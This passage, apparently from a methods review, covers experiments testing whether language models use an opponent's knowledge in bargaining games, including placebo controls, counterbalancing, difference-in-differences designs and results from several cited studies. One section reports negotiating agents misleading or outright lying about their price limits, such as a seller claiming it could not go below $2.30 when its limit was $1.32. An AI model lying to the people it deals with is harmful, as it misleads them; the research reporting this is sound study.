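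For the model Falcon, trivia reduced expected switching by 4.8 percentage points compared with no text, and the partner's real message reduced it by 4.4. For Qwen, trivia reduced it by 7.4 points and the real message by 12.9, so the irrelevant text had more than half the effect of the real message. But when the same trivia was formatted as a message from the partner, switching increased in all four models. A placebo therefore has to match the real message in format as well as length.

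A single minimal pair tests only one way of stating the seller's knowledge, so any effect it shows might come from the particular verb. The experimenter should write a set of paraphrases, such as "The seller is aware that you can pay $2.00" and "Your $2.00 limit is no secret to the seller", each with a matching statement of ignorance. Someone else should check that they all state the same knowledge. "The seller has found out your limit", for example, suggests that the seller went looking for it, which tells the buyer something else about the seller.

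Labels and order also matter, because every prompt has to mention one agent and one option first. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, studied models in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if neither does. Although the two players faced identical payoffs, the agent mentioned first in the prompt mostly defected throughout, while the second more often cooperated or let its choice depend on the other's moves. Huynh and colleagues suggest that models treat the first-named agent as having higher status, but they didn't test this. They also inferred each agent's strategy with a classifier, a program that matches a sequence of moves to one of four textbook strategies, so the result depends partly on how well those four fit.

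Translating the prompts had large effects in the same study. In a three-player game about contributing to a common pool, cooperation rates differed by up to 29 percentage points between English and Vietnamese. The direction of the effect is less certain. For the prisoner's dilemma, the main text ranks Vietnamese second to Arabic for constant defection, but the appendix reports that Vietnamese prompts produced the most unconditional cooperation.

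Counterbalancing the prompts rules out the explanation that a model favors a position or a letter. Half of the prompts name the buyer first and half name the seller first, and the order and labels of the options are balanced in the same way. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of safety scenarios built on game theory, shuffled the options in its coordination problems. The models' scores fell by 10.5 percentage points on average, which means some of their apparent skill had come from the position of the right option.

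Lorè and colleagues did not counterbalance the options, which were always A and B with A listed first, or the order of the payoffs. In all four games, A was also the option that left both players better off if both chose it. When agents could exchange messages, they chose A 18 to 23 percentage points more often, depending on the game. Messages may have helped the models cooperate, or they may have strengthened a preference for the first letter on the list.

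A fixed preference for one letter can't explain everything in the data, because 91.5% of the Qwen agents switched at every opportunity in the games without messages. But the supplement acknowledges that these games were never rerun with the labels swapped or the order reversed, and calls this an unresolved question. Researchers who look for a model's beliefs in its internal activations need to run the same check on labels.

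### Ruling out recall and misreading

A model may also give a good answer because its training data described the game. Many textbooks and papers cover the ultimatum game, often with the offers people typically make, so a model could reproduce those offers without working out anything about the responder. Experimenters try to rule this out by disguising the game, for example by having two laboratories divide hours on a shared microscope instead of two people dividing ten dollars.

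A model may still recognize a familiar game when it is disguised. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) turned tic-tac-toe into a game about picking numbers from 1 to 9. The numbers correspond to the cells of a magic square whose rows, columns and diagonals each add up to 15, so getting three in a row becomes picking three numbers with that sum. The models played about as well as before, and summaries of their reasoning often named tic-tac-toe. The paper takes this as a sign that models infer the structure from the rules instead of matching the familiar board. But in a bargaining experiment, a model that recognizes the ultimatum game in a story about microscopes can still recall the usual offer. A stronger test changes the numbers so that the usual offer is a poor one.

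A model can also fail a test because it misread the rules. To check for this, experimenters ask it questions with known answers. *Indirect tipping* (2026) tested four models on nine kinds of questions about a repeated game, each in 100 random situations. All four gave the highest and lowest possible payoffs correctly every time. They were right 68% to 97% of the time when asked how often a player had chosen a given action so far, and one model, Llama, correctly looked up the payoff for a pair of actions only 82% of the time. A model that miscounts earlier moves might ignore an opponent's knowledge for non-strategic reasons.

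For the rice buyer, the essential questions are "Does the seller know your limit?" and "Can the seller still change its price?" They should be asked in a separate conversation, because answering them just before making an offer would draw the model's attention to the seller's knowledge. A correct answer shows only that the model can report the fact when asked, and it may still ignore it when bargaining.

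When a model has to infer from a story who knows what, an error could come from the inference or from how the model uses it. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) tests whether models act correctly on what a teammate or an opponent knows about the contents of a container. In a control version, the prompt states what each character knows. For one group of models, this raised the share of correct actions on the teammate items from 44.0% to 51.7%, but the uncertainty range for the second figure is 28.8% to 74.6%, so the change could easily be noise. If the inference had been the main obstacle, stating what each character knows should have helped more clearly.

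### Running the games

If two models bargain with each other, changing one model's prompt soon affects how both behave. A scripted seller prevents this by following the same rules in every information condition, so any difference in the buyer's behavior comes from the buyer's own prompt.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun say that claims about whether models reason about their opponents would require scripted partners, which their study did not use. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) uses programmed opponents. Some follow simple behavioral rules. Others keep explicit beliefs about the model and update them during the game, so the experimenter knows exactly what they believe at every point and can reveal it to the model or withhold it.

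Lorè and colleagues went further in their replays by freezing the entire game up to the decision under study. This shows the immediate effect of one piece of text, but it can miss effects that build up. For Granite, another of their models, messages reduced switching by 73.5 percentage points over complete games, yet in the replays the partner's latest message made almost no difference. The large effect must depend on something that accumulates, such as earlier messages or the model's own past statements. Experimenters therefore need both scripted and free games to find out whether a model responds to knowledge and whether that response matters over a whole negotiation.

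Before analyzing any results, the experimenter should confirm that the recorded actions are the model's own. Pechon-Elkins and Chun limited each answer to 1,024 tokens (word fragments). Some models used up the limit on hidden reasoning and returned no answer, and the software filled in a default move without marking it. In the bluffing game, this happened for 1,274 of the 1,280 moves recorded for Kimi K2, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The default was never a bluff, so mixing it with real moves lowered the average bluffing rate to about 34%, which coincidentally matched the equilibrium rate that the first release had wrongly derived. In an auction game, the default was the equilibrium bid, so a model that returned no answer appeared to bid perfectly.

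Repeated sampling deals with chance. Models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can yield an offer of $1.20 on one run and $1.40 on the next, and a difference between two single runs says very little. But many answers to one prompt do not amount to many independent tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an experimenter collects 100 offers for each of eight wordings, and that wording accounts for a fifth of all the variation in offers. The 800 offers then contain only as much information about the average as

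800 / (1 + 99 × 0.2) ≈ 38

independent ones. Error estimates should therefore treat each wording or scenario as one unit. The same applies to rounds within a game. Lorè and colleagues calculated their uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole pairs of players, because the two agents' choices over ten rounds depend on one another.

The last step before collecting data is preregistration, in which the experimenter publishes the wordings, the prediction, the number of runs, the rules for discarding answers and the planned analysis. Without it, someone who tries eight wordings and several measures of behavior can report whichever combination shows an effect, perhaps without noticing that they have selected it. Pechon-Elkins and Chun call for a preregistered study of framing as the most important follow-up to their own. Preregistration would not have prevented their false zeros, because a registered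 analysis can still contain a bug. Running the analysis beforehand on made-up data with a known answer would probably have exposed the bug, and they were able to correct the results because they had kept the transcripts.

### The difference in differences

These controls remove many rival explanations, but the sentence about the seller's knowledge still has to contain words that its counterpart lacks. The central test estimates the effect of those words in a situation where the seller's knowledge cannot matter, and subtracts it. Let *K* be 1 if the seller knows the buyer's limit and 0 if not. Let *P* be 1 if that knowledge can affect the buyer's payoff and 0 if it can't. With *y* for the model's action, here its offer, the strategic part of its response is

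[*y*(*K*=1, *P*=1) − *y*(*K*=0, *P*=1)] − [*y*(*K*=1, *P*=0) − *y*(*K*=0, *P*=0)]

Economists call this a difference in differences. The first bracket contains the response to the seller's knowledge plus the effect of the wording, while the second contains only the effect of the wording, because a strategic buyer has no reason to offer more to a seller that can't use what it knows.

The rice sale can supply all four conditions. The buyer makes a single offer and knows that the seller's cost is $1.00. The prompt also says that the seller accepts any offer that gives it at least 40% of the gain it believes the sale creates. If the seller doesn't know a buyer's limit, it assumes $1.50. A seller who assumes $1.50 expects a gain of 50 cents and accepts $1.20, while a seller who knows the true limit of $2.00 expects a gain of $1.00 and requires at least $1.40.

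When *P* = 1, the seller applies this rule today, using whatever it now knows. When *P* = 0, it applied the rule yesterday, before learning anything about this buyer, and cannot change its price. In that case $1.20 is enough, whether or not the seller has since learned the limit. The same prices and percentages appear in all four prompts, and the best offer is $1.40 in only one of them. A buyer that plays perfectly would score

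(1.40 − 1.20) − (1.20 − 1.20) = 0.20

The next table shows invented average offers from a model.

| | Seller doesn't know the limit (*K* = 0) | Seller knows the limit (*K* = 1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller can use the knowledge (*P* = 1) | $1.25 | $1.46 | $0.21 |
| Seller cannot use it (*P* = 0) | $1.24 | $1.33 | $0.09 |

The model raised its offer by 21 cents in the first row, but it also raised it by 9 cents when the seller's knowledge was useless. The strategic part is therefore 21 − 9 = 12 cents, or 60% of the 20 cents that perfect play predicts. An experimenter who ran only the first row would find almost exactly the predicted response.

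The experimenter then has to compare the 12 cents with the spread across paraphrases. Suppose they repeated the whole test with eight wordings and got strategic parts of 4, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15, 17 and 20 cents. The average is 12, and a 95% confidence interval from these eight values runs from about 8 to 16 cents. The response varies in size but is positive under every wording. Now suppose a second model gave −14, −6, 0, 5, 13, 21, 30 and 47 cents. The average is still 12, but the interval runs from about −5 to 29. This model may have no general response to the seller's knowledge, and an experimenter who happened to choose only the last wording would have reported an effect of 47 cents. Collecting more offers per wording would measure each of the eight values more precisely, but it would not reduce the differences between wordings.

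In other designs, *P* is about the payoffs, or about whether a message can be of any use to its sender, rather than about when the seller sets its price.

Lorè and colleagues used the same arithmetic for a different purpose. They varied whether the partner had just chosen A or B, and whether it promised in its message to seek mutual benefit or to put its own score first. Compared with the cooperative message, the selfish one raised Gemma's expected switching by 11.9 percentage points after the partner had chosen A, but lowered it by 24.3 points after B. Averaging over the two histories would give a drop of about 6 points and hide two larger effects in opposite directions.

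### What the test still misses

The subtraction works only if the words have the same effect whether or not the seller can use its knowledge, and they may not. A model told that the price was fixed yesterday could give less weight to everything else about the seller, including the repeated figure of $2.00. The second bracket would then underestimate the effect of the words, and the subtraction would overestimate the strategic part. Adding the placebo sentence to both rows is a partial check. The sister's knowledge should not affect offers in either row, so if it raises them more when the seller is free to set a price, the two rows are not comparable.

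A learned association between particular phrases and behavior is harder to rule out. Stories and negotiation manuals contain many scenes in which one side discovers the other's limit, is free to exploit it, and gets a better price. A model trained on such text could offer more in the condition where the test expects it to, without using the seller's rule. Testing with paraphrases helps only if the association is tied to specific words, but the model may have learned it for the whole type of scene.

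One way to test whether a model has merely learned to give ground to an informed opponent is to reverse the correct response. Suppose the seller assumes that unknown buyers will pay up to $3.00, so it expects a gain of $2.00 from the trade and demands a price of $1.80. If it learns that this buyer's limit is only $2.00, it settles for $1.40. The buyer should therefore offer 40 cents less when the seller knows its limit, but a model with the learned habit will offer more. A model that passes both the original and reversed versions could still be relying on some richer association, but the less familiar the rules, the closer that explanation comes to saying that the model works out what the seller will do.

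The difference in differences also doesn't measure whether the response was good. In the invented example, the model offered an informed seller $1.46 on average when $1.40 would have been enough. A strategic response has to serve the agent's goal, so the experimenter must report earnings as well as offers. *Beyond Successful Play* scores three things separately: whether a model predicts its opponent's action, whether its own move suits its role in the game, and what it earns.

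## Price bargaining with one informed side

Learning the most a buyer will pay should not make a rice seller earn less, unless the buyer finds out and bargains differently. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran such sales with five recent language models, informed sellers earned much less than uninformed ones, and informed buyers also did worse than uninformed ones.

### Ten groceries and five models

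The experiment used ten cheap groceries, including rice, salt, bananas and canned tuna. The experimenters split each item's price range in half. For each negotiation, they drew the seller's limit from the lower half and the buyer's from the upper half. For rice, these halves were $1.20 to $2.10 and $2.10 to $3.00. In each of up to six rounds, both agents sent a message and named a price at the same time. They traded at the midpoint of the two prices as soon as the bid was at least as high as the ask. If six rounds passed without a deal, both got nothing.

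Copies of the same model played both roles in each negotiation (self-play). The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, a small model. Each model negotiated over every grocery eight times in each of the four information conditions, for 80 negotiations per condition. The lowest deal rate in any condition was 97.5%.

The table gives the seller's average share of the surplus for two of the models. It arranges the four conditions by what each side knows, which makes the pattern easier to see than in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' original list.

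| | Seller knows the buyer's limit | Seller has only a range |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, buyer knows the seller's limit | 48.1% | 68.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, buyer has only a range | 28.7% | 47.3% |
| GPT-5.5, buyer knows the seller's limit | 49.9% | 66.6% |
| GPT-5.5, buyer has only a range | 40.8% | 56.0% |

Being informed lowered the share of Sonnet's sellers by 20 percentage points when the buyer was also informed and by 19 when the buyer wasn't. For GPT-5.5's sellers, the drops were 17 and 15 points, respectively. Being informed also lowered the buyers' shares. Sonnet's buyers got 18 points less when the seller was also informed and 21 less when the seller wasn't, and GPT-5.5's buyers got 9 and 11 points less, respectively.

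The other three models also lost by being informed in every such comparison, but by widely varying amounts. Qwen's informed sellers gave up 22 or 18 points, while its informed buyers gave up only 2 or 6, which could be noise. The paper gives no margins of error for these shares. In all five models, whenever only one side was informed, the uninformed side took more than half of the surplus, with uninformed buyers getting 58% to 70% and uninformed sellers 62% to 68%.

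The two effects are also almost exactly additive. Sonnet's sellers lost about the same amount from being informed whether or not the buyer was informed, so the split with both sides informed was nearly the same as with neither informed. Two agents would produce this pattern if each reacted to the figures in its own prompt and ignored what the other side knew.

### Whose knowledge changed

The prompts are consistent with that interpretation but can't confirm it, because no agent was told that the other side knew its limit.

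When the seller was informed, the only change to the buyer's prompt was the removal of the sentence saying that the seller had only a range. The seller more likely acted differently because of its own new figure. The buyer may instead have bargained harder because the sentence was gone, but that would be a strange response, since a buyer who inferred from the omission that the seller was informed should expect a tougher seller. The experiment therefore shows models responding to their own information but gives no evidence that they respond to the other side's.

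Informed sellers in the "buyer unaware" condition read that the buyer didn't know their limit. A strategic seller could have used this to hold out for more than in the full-information condition, but the seller's share was 9 to 19 points lower in four of the models and 1 point lower in Qwen. The buyers also bargained harder, so the drop doesn't prove that the sellers ignored what they read. It shows only that any gain from it was too small to offset the harder bargaining. The paper doesn't report average opening offers, which would settle the question, but the code is public and anyone could rerun the games to collect them.

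These results all come from a single prompt template, so it is also unclear how much the losses would vary with the wording. Miceli-Barone and colleagues wrote 4,561 scenarios with prices up to $10,000 but used only the first ten in the cheapest group. They tried alternating offers in a few preliminary runs and found qualitatively similar results.

### How a known limit can cost money

Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the informed side concedes towards an extreme first offer from the uninformed side. A simple calculation illustrates how large this effect could be. It assumes that the rice seller's limit is $1.65 and the buyer's is $2.55, each in the middle of its range. Each agent opens with the best price its prompt gives it reason to hope for, and the two then concede at the same speed until they meet. An informed seller opens at $2.55 because it knows the buyer can't pay more,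 while an uninformed seller opens at $3.00, the top of the range for the buyer's limit. An informed buyer opens at $1.65 and an uninformed one at $1.20.

If only the seller is informed, the opening offers are $2.55 and $1.20, the two sides meet at about $1.88, and the seller gets 25% of the 90-cent surplus. If only the buyer is informed, they meet at about $2.33 and the seller gets 75%. In the other two conditions they meet at $2.10 and split the surplus evenly. With Sonnet, the seller's shares were 29%, 68%, 48% and 47%. These are close to the rule's predictions, even though under the rule neither side considers what the other knows.

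The conversations in the paper's appendix fit this explanation. In all five that involve these models, the final price is within ten cents of the midpoint between the two first offers. An Opus seller that had been given only a range for the buyer's limit asked $3.20 for a loaf of bread, noting privately that this was "near the top of the buyer's prior range". The buyer had offered $1.50, and they settled at $2.30. Both informed buyers opened above the floor they had been given. One offered $2.30 for rice although it had been told the seller would accept $2.08, so its first offer gave up 22 cents of a 50-cent surplus. Five conversations chosen to illustrate other things are thin evidence, but the explanation is easy to test by giving the uninformed side a range that stops at the opponent's true limit. If that removed the uninformed side's advantage, the ranges would be responsible for it.

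An older experiment found an effect in the opposite direction. Deng and colleagues had two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, an outdated Google model, make alternating offers, with the seller going first. The seller's cost was always $1,000, and the buyer's limit went up to $2,900. Both agents were told to close the deal quickly, even at a slightly worse price. When each knew the other's limit, the seller captured about 78% of the surplus, averaged over buyers' limits of $2,000 or more. When only the buyer was informed, the seller's share fell to about 50%. They concluded that language models can effectively exploit asymmetric information.

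Their prompts support the narrower conclusion that knowing the buyer's limit was worth about 28 points to the seller. Between these two conditions, they remove the buyer's limit from the seller's prompt and list no new prompt for the buyer. The buyer therefore had no extra information to use, and its listed instructions didn't mention that the seller no longer knew its limit. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiment, the same loss of information made sellers 16 to 22 points better off.

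Opening offers may explain both results. A seller in the grocery experiment that didn't know the buyer's limit still had a range for it, and the top of the range was above the true limit, so the seller could open higher than if it had known the limit. Gemini's uninformed seller had no range. In every conversation with such a seller that Deng and colleagues print, it opens at $2,000, twice its cost. If the buyer can pay $2,500, a seller that knows this can open above $2,000. Learning the limit would therefore tend to lower the first offer in the grocery experiment and raise it in the other. This is a conjecture, because the printed conversations come from a different condition, with patient agents and a buyer's limit of $1,100, and the two experiments also used different models and rules for making offers.

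Deng and colleagues also ran negotiations in which neither side knew the other's limit. The agents completed about 92% of the worthwhile trades, and their prices were on average about 8.7% of the surplus away from an even split. A price near the middle is therefore poor evidence that either agent has worked out what the other will accept.

### Does theory predict the opposite?

Miceli-Barone and colleagues describe their result as the reverse of what game theory predicts. They say an informed party can capture most of the surplus by making a take-it-or-leave-it offer, citing Samuelson (1984), or by delaying strategically, citing Grossman and Perry (1986). Neither strategy fits this game well, because both agents name prices at the same time, so neither can make a final offer, and a deal in round six is worth as much as a deal in round one.

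The ranges matter even more because for rice they meet at $2.10 without overlapping, so both sides can always accept that price. If each agent expects the other to name $2.10 in every round, it can't do better by naming another price, regardless of who is informed. Over many random draws, $2.10 gives each side half of the surplus on average. An even split in all four conditions is therefore consistent with theory, and an informed side that fails to take most of the surplus hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

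But theory rules out what the models did, at least for agents that want as much money as possible. Suppose that only the seller is informed and that the two always reach a deal. A seller whose limit is $2.10 must get at least $2.10. A seller whose limit is $1.30, facing the same buyer, can copy everything the $2.10 seller would do. The buyer can't tell them apart, so the $1.30 seller can also get at least $2.10. Informed sellers should therefore receive at least half of the surplus on average. The models' informed sellers received 28% to 42%, and a few failed deals can't explain a gap that large. By the same argument with the roles reversed, informed buyers should also get at least half, but they got 32% to 37%.

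The informed side did underperform, since it should have captured at least half of the surplus, but the claim that it should have captured most of it is too strong. When neither side is informed, the argument applies to both sides and fixes the price at exactly $2.10.

It is also unclear whether the agents were trying to earn as much as they could. The published prompt gives each agent a role, a limit and a short persona, but no instruction to maximize earnings. The rice seller is described as aiming for "a modest profit", and the buyer as willing to pay a bit for convenience. An agent that made a moderate opening offer because it knew roughly what would be fair could have been following its persona. Calling its concession a strategic failure assumes that its goal was to earn as much as possible.

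### Honesty and credulity scores

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also measured how truthful the agents were about their own limits and how readily they believed each other. GPT-5.2 read each conversation along with both true limits and scored honesty and credulity from 0 to 4. An honesty score of 0 means an outright lie about one's limit, 1 means a misleading claim, and 2 means withholding information without misleading. A credulity score of 2 means weighing the other side's claims critically, and higher scores mean more trust.

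When only one side was informed, the informed agents averaged between 1.01 and 1.26 for honesty in all five models. They usually misled the other side without quite lying, but some lied outright. For example, the Opus bread seller insisted it couldn't go below $2.30 when its actual limit was $1.32. The uninformed agents averaged between 2.25 and 2.69 for credulity.

These scores don't explain the prices, since the less honest side got a worse deal than the more trusting side. When discussing honesty, Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute the price gaps to concessions by the uninformed side, but their tables show prices moving in that side's favor. Elsewhere in the paper they give a more plausible explanation, that the misleading claims weren't credible enough to move the price.

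The scores are also little help in judging whether agents drop false claims about a limit the other side knows, because the judge never scored the full-information condition. Sellers were about equally misleading whether they knew the buyer's exact limit (1.04 to 1.25) or only a range for it (0.96 to 1.35). In both cases, sellers were told in their prompts that the buyer didn't know the seller's limit, so they had the same reason to mislead. But a fixed habit of overstating costs would produce the same scores.

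One difference that looks more promising is that uninformed agents were less credulous when neither side was informed, with averages from 1.44 to 2.05. Their prompts in that condition included an extra sentence stating that the opponent also had only a range. They may have reasoned that an uninformed opponent has more to gain from seeking information. But the opponent's conduct also differed, and the change in credulity could come from the judge, GPT-5.2, whose instructions were different too. It read a paragraph describing the asymmetry and gave two scores when one side was informed, but read a different paragraph and gave four scores when neither was.

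Relying on a single judge is a weakness. The judge, GPT-5.2, was also one of the five models under test, so it graded its own conversations as well as its competitors', and the paper reports no check against human ratings. The honesty scale mixes truthfulness with generosity, since its top score goes to an agent that helps the other side against its own interest. The judge also applied the scale loosely in one printed example. A Qwen seller with a limit of $2.08 called $2.65 "the market rate" and described $2.45 as a bit tight. The judge gave it a 0, the score for lying about a limit, although the seller never stated one.

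The experiment also cannot show whether honesty increases earnings. Each model bargained with itself and almost always reached a deal, so its average earnings across both roles almost had to be about half of the surplus, as they were.

### When the buyer always holds the secret

Results from supply-chain bargaining cast doubt on any general rule about who benefits from information. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied bargaining between a seller that makes goods for $30 a unit and a shop that resells them for $60. Only the shop knows whether demand will be high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. The seller's prompt gives each level a 50% chance. The two agents take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds.

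The best order is 80 units when demand is high, with an expected surplus of about $2,160, and 40 units when demand is low, with an expected surplus of about $960. A high-demand shop therefore has a reason to hide its demand. If it orders like a low-demand shop, the seller may accept less money, though the smaller order loses part of the surplus. The buyer's prompt states explicitly that the seller doesn't know the level of demand.

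Liang and Xu tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, first in self-play. The informed buyer's share of the surplus ranged from 38% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for Qwen3-Max, with Gemini-3-Pro at 54%. The nine-model average was 53.5%, compared with 45.2% in the computed equilibrium. The uninformed side had the advantage in the grocery experiment, but neither side consistently had it in this game. The design can't show what the information was worth, because the buyer was informed in every negotiation and the seller in none. Any given share could reflect the buyer's private information, the role of buyer or the tendencies of the particular model.

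Role and model clearly matter. When Qwen3-Max bought from GPT-5.2 or Gemini-3-Pro instead of from itself, its share fell from 91% to about 60%, even though it held the same secret. Most of its success in self-play was due to a seller that gave in easily. The grocery experiment used only self-play, so its results may also depend on how each model behaves against a copy of itself. An informed Sonnet seller might do much better or much worse against a GPT-5.5 buyer.

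Some buyers seem to have hidden high demand. Liang and Xu used a language model to classify the strategy behind each turn. High-demand buyers imitated low-demand ones in 13.8% of their turns on average, while low-demand buyers did the equivalent in 1.3%. High-demand buyers also ended up with 74 units on average, when 80 would have been best. But when they made the first offer, they asked for about 78 units, which immediately reveals their high demand. Impatient buyers hid their demand the least, although in the equilibrium they have the strongest reason to hide it.

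Showing that this concealment is a response to the seller's ignorance would require a condition in which the seller knows the demand and the buyer is told that the seller knows. In the present design, buyers may also have ordered less because they miscalculated, as weaker models often did. GPT-4o-mini's buyers accepted an expected loss in about a third of their agreements, even though they knew more about demand than the seller did.

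One additional experiment comes closer to testing whether models respond to what other parties know. Liang and Xu changed the probability that the seller assigned to high demand from 50% to 30% or 70%. The buyer's prompt includes this number, so the buyer knows what the seller believes. A strategic buyer with high demand should find it easier to pass as a low-demand buyer when the seller already expects low demand. The main findings about efficiency and differences between providers held under these changes. However, Liang and Xu didn't repeat their strategy classification for these games, so they can't say whether buyers hid high demand more often when it was easier to hide.

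The models did react to the other side's patience. Both prompts give both agents' discount factors, which determine how much value each agent loses from a round of delay. The buyer's share was 40% when it was much less patient than the seller and 71% when it was much more patient. Theory predicts 13% and 91%, so the models moved in the right direction but stayed much closer to an even split. However, changing the discount factors changes the payoffs, so this result doesn't show how models respond when only knowledge changes.

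Liang and Xu also summarize two earlier studies of supply-chain agents. In *Talking terms* (2026), Kirshner and co-authors found that language models were more inclined than people to reach agreement, which raised efficiency but possibly also inequality. Hasija and Castillo (2025) found that agents in the buyer's role outperformed those in the supplier's role through anchoring, or pulling the outcome towards an early number. If buyers tend to have this advantage anyway, a design that always informs the buyer will overstate the value of information.

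### Bargaining power with knowledge held fixed

To use a good alternative of its own, a model only has to hold out for more. This is easier than using an opponent's knowledge, which requires working out how the opponent will behave. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested the easier skill in negotiations over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The buyer would pay up to $235,000 and the seller would accept $225,000, and both limits stayed private throughout. Four small OpenAI models each negotiated against themselves 100 times. An earlier experiment provided data on how people negotiated in the same situation.

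People typically settled at $230,000, an even split. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000, the seller's private limit, which leaves the seller with no gain. The estimated anchor of the buyers' offers was also $225,000 for all four models, although buyers weren't supposed to know the limit. Some sellers had disclosed it early, against their instructions, but a buyer might have picked $225,000 anyway because it is a round number a little below the asking price.

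Shah and colleagues then varied each side's time pressure and its alternatives to a deal. A seller with a good alternative and plenty of time should get a higher price than one with a poor alternative and a deadline. These are the median prices when the prompt described the house and recent sales nearby:

| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | $232,500 | $232,500 |
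| GPT-4.1-nano | $235,000 | $235,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $235,000 |

None of the four models got a better price for the strong seller, and o4-mini got a much better one for the weak seller. Deleting the description of the house and the nearby sales had a larger effect on GPT-4.1-mini than reversing the seller's strength did. Its median price fell to $225,000 in all six scenarios, even though neither side's limit had changed. The drop was $5,000 to $8,800 in a negotiation with only $10,000 of surplus to divide. A buyer and seller could reasonably use nearby sales to guess at each other's limits, so the description is relevant, but a strong alternative should matter at least as much.

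Shah and colleagues conclude that negotiating ability doesn't improve with better models, but they tested only four small models from one company, which is too few to support that conclusion. In Liang and Xu's study, the newer models did at least move the price towards the more patient side. Before testing whether a model responds to what the other side knows, experimenters should check that it uses its own bargaining power. A model that ignores a good alternative in its own prompt will probably fail the harder test too, and that failure wouldn't show anything specific about how it handles the other side's knowledge.

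## Trading experiments that vary how much is disclosed

Informed buyers and sellers did worse than uninformed ones in the grocery negotiations, but in a larger set of experiments by Erdogan and colleagues, many models used exact information about the other side to take more for themselves. They tested four models from OpenAI (GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol), two from Google (Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash), two from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5) and two from xAI (Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.7). In the main experiments, copies of the same model played every role, and every agent was prompted to maximize its own gain.

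### Three markets and three levels of disclosure

In the simplest market, a buyer and a seller bargain over a single item. The prompts state that the seller's cost and the buyer's value each lie between 20 and 100, with every amount in that range equally likely. The agents take turns for two, four or six messages, and whoever sends the last message can only accept or reject.

In resource trade, two agents swap units of two goods. Each starts with more of the good that the other values more, and both know who has what. They have eight messages, and again the last one can't contain a new offer.

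In the double auction, three buyers and three sellers each submit one price without seeing anyone else's. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest ask, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. Each pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices, and trading stops at the first pair whose bid is lower than its ask.

The instructions stay the same across information conditions, and only the disclosed facts change:

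| Market | Least | Coarse | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Own cost or value | Also that a profitable price exists | Also the other side's exact figure |
| Resource trade | Own values | Also which good the other agent prefers | Also the other agent's exact values |
| Double auction | Own cost or value | Also the rankings of buyers by value and sellers by cost | Also everyone's exact figures |

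### Scoring offers and outcomes

In a trading market built from one of Erdogan and colleagues' value profiles, agent A has two units of X and one of Y, while agent B has one of X and two of Y. A values each X at 45 and each Y at 55. B values each X at 95 and each Y at 5.

If A gives both its X for both of B's Y, A gains 2 × 55 − 2 × 45 = 20 and B gains 2 × 95 − 2 × 5 = 180, for a total of 200, the most this market can produce. If A instead counters by offering only one X for the two Y, A would gain 110 − 45 = 65 and B would gain 95 − 10 = 85, for a total of 150. This is an extractive counteroffer, one that increases the proposer's own gain but reduces the total compared with the other side's previous offer.

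Under coarse disclosure, A knows that B prefers X but can't tell whether B would still gain from giving up two Y for one X. If A is told B's exact values, it can calculate that B would gain.

Erdogan and colleagues score each outcome from 0 for no trade to 1 for the best possible result. Realized performance is the score of the actual outcome. Candidate quality is the score of the best offer made that would have left neither agent worse off. The realization gap is candidate quality minus realized performance. If the agents in this example discuss the full swap but settle on one X for two Y, candidate quality is 1, realized performance is 0.75 and the gap is 0.25.

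In bargaining, every deal creates the same total gain, so the score measures how evenly the agents divide it. With cost *c*, value *v* and price *p*, it is

4(*v* − *p*)(*p* − *c*) / (*v* − *c*)²

For the rice, a price of $1.50 scores 1 and a price of $1.90 scores 0.36. The score reflects a market designer's goal, which the agents weren't told to pursue. A seller who gets $1.99 has done its job very well, but the deal scores only 0.04.

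### More extraction in resource trade

GPT-6 Sol used exact values much more when the second mover had more to extract. In those 30 markets, its agents averaged 0.63 extractive counteroffers per negotiation under coarse disclosure and 1.50 under full disclosure. The second mover's gain rose by 11.1% of the maximum total, but the first mover's fell by 22.5%. Opus 5.5 also made more extractive counteroffers in these markets, up from 0.63 to 1.13. Across all 90 markets, GPT-6 Sol's realized gains fell from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum.

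Other models benefited from the same disclosure. GPT-6 Luna's realized gains rose from 68.9% to 79.0%, although it too made more extractive counteroffers, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 72.1% to 85.6%. These two had missed many good trades under coarse disclosure, so exact values could help them find better ones, whereas GPT-6 Sol had already found almost all of them. In harder markets, every model had more good trades left to find. With ten goods instead of two, full disclosure improved the best offers of all ten models and the realized gains of nine.

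The increase in extraction meets most of the definition of a strategic response. An agent that asks for more because it has calculated that the other will still gain is predicting the other's behavior to serve its own stated goal. But the trading prompt instructs agents to calculate the other side's gain from each deal they are seriously considering, when they have exact values, and then to seek the best deal for themselves among those the other would probably accept. It also states that equal gains and full exchange aren't objectives. The experiment therefore shows that several models can follow this procedure when instructed to, but not whether they would use it without the instructions.

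Another test suggests that the stated goal matters. Erdogan and colleagues had a third copy of the model propose trades to maximize the total gain, and either agent could refuse them. For the four models they tested, this mediator did best with exact values and came close to the maximum, whereas direct negotiation on the same markets went better under coarse disclosure. The mediator also worked under different rules, so the goal may not explain the whole difference.

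### Bargaining with a final offer

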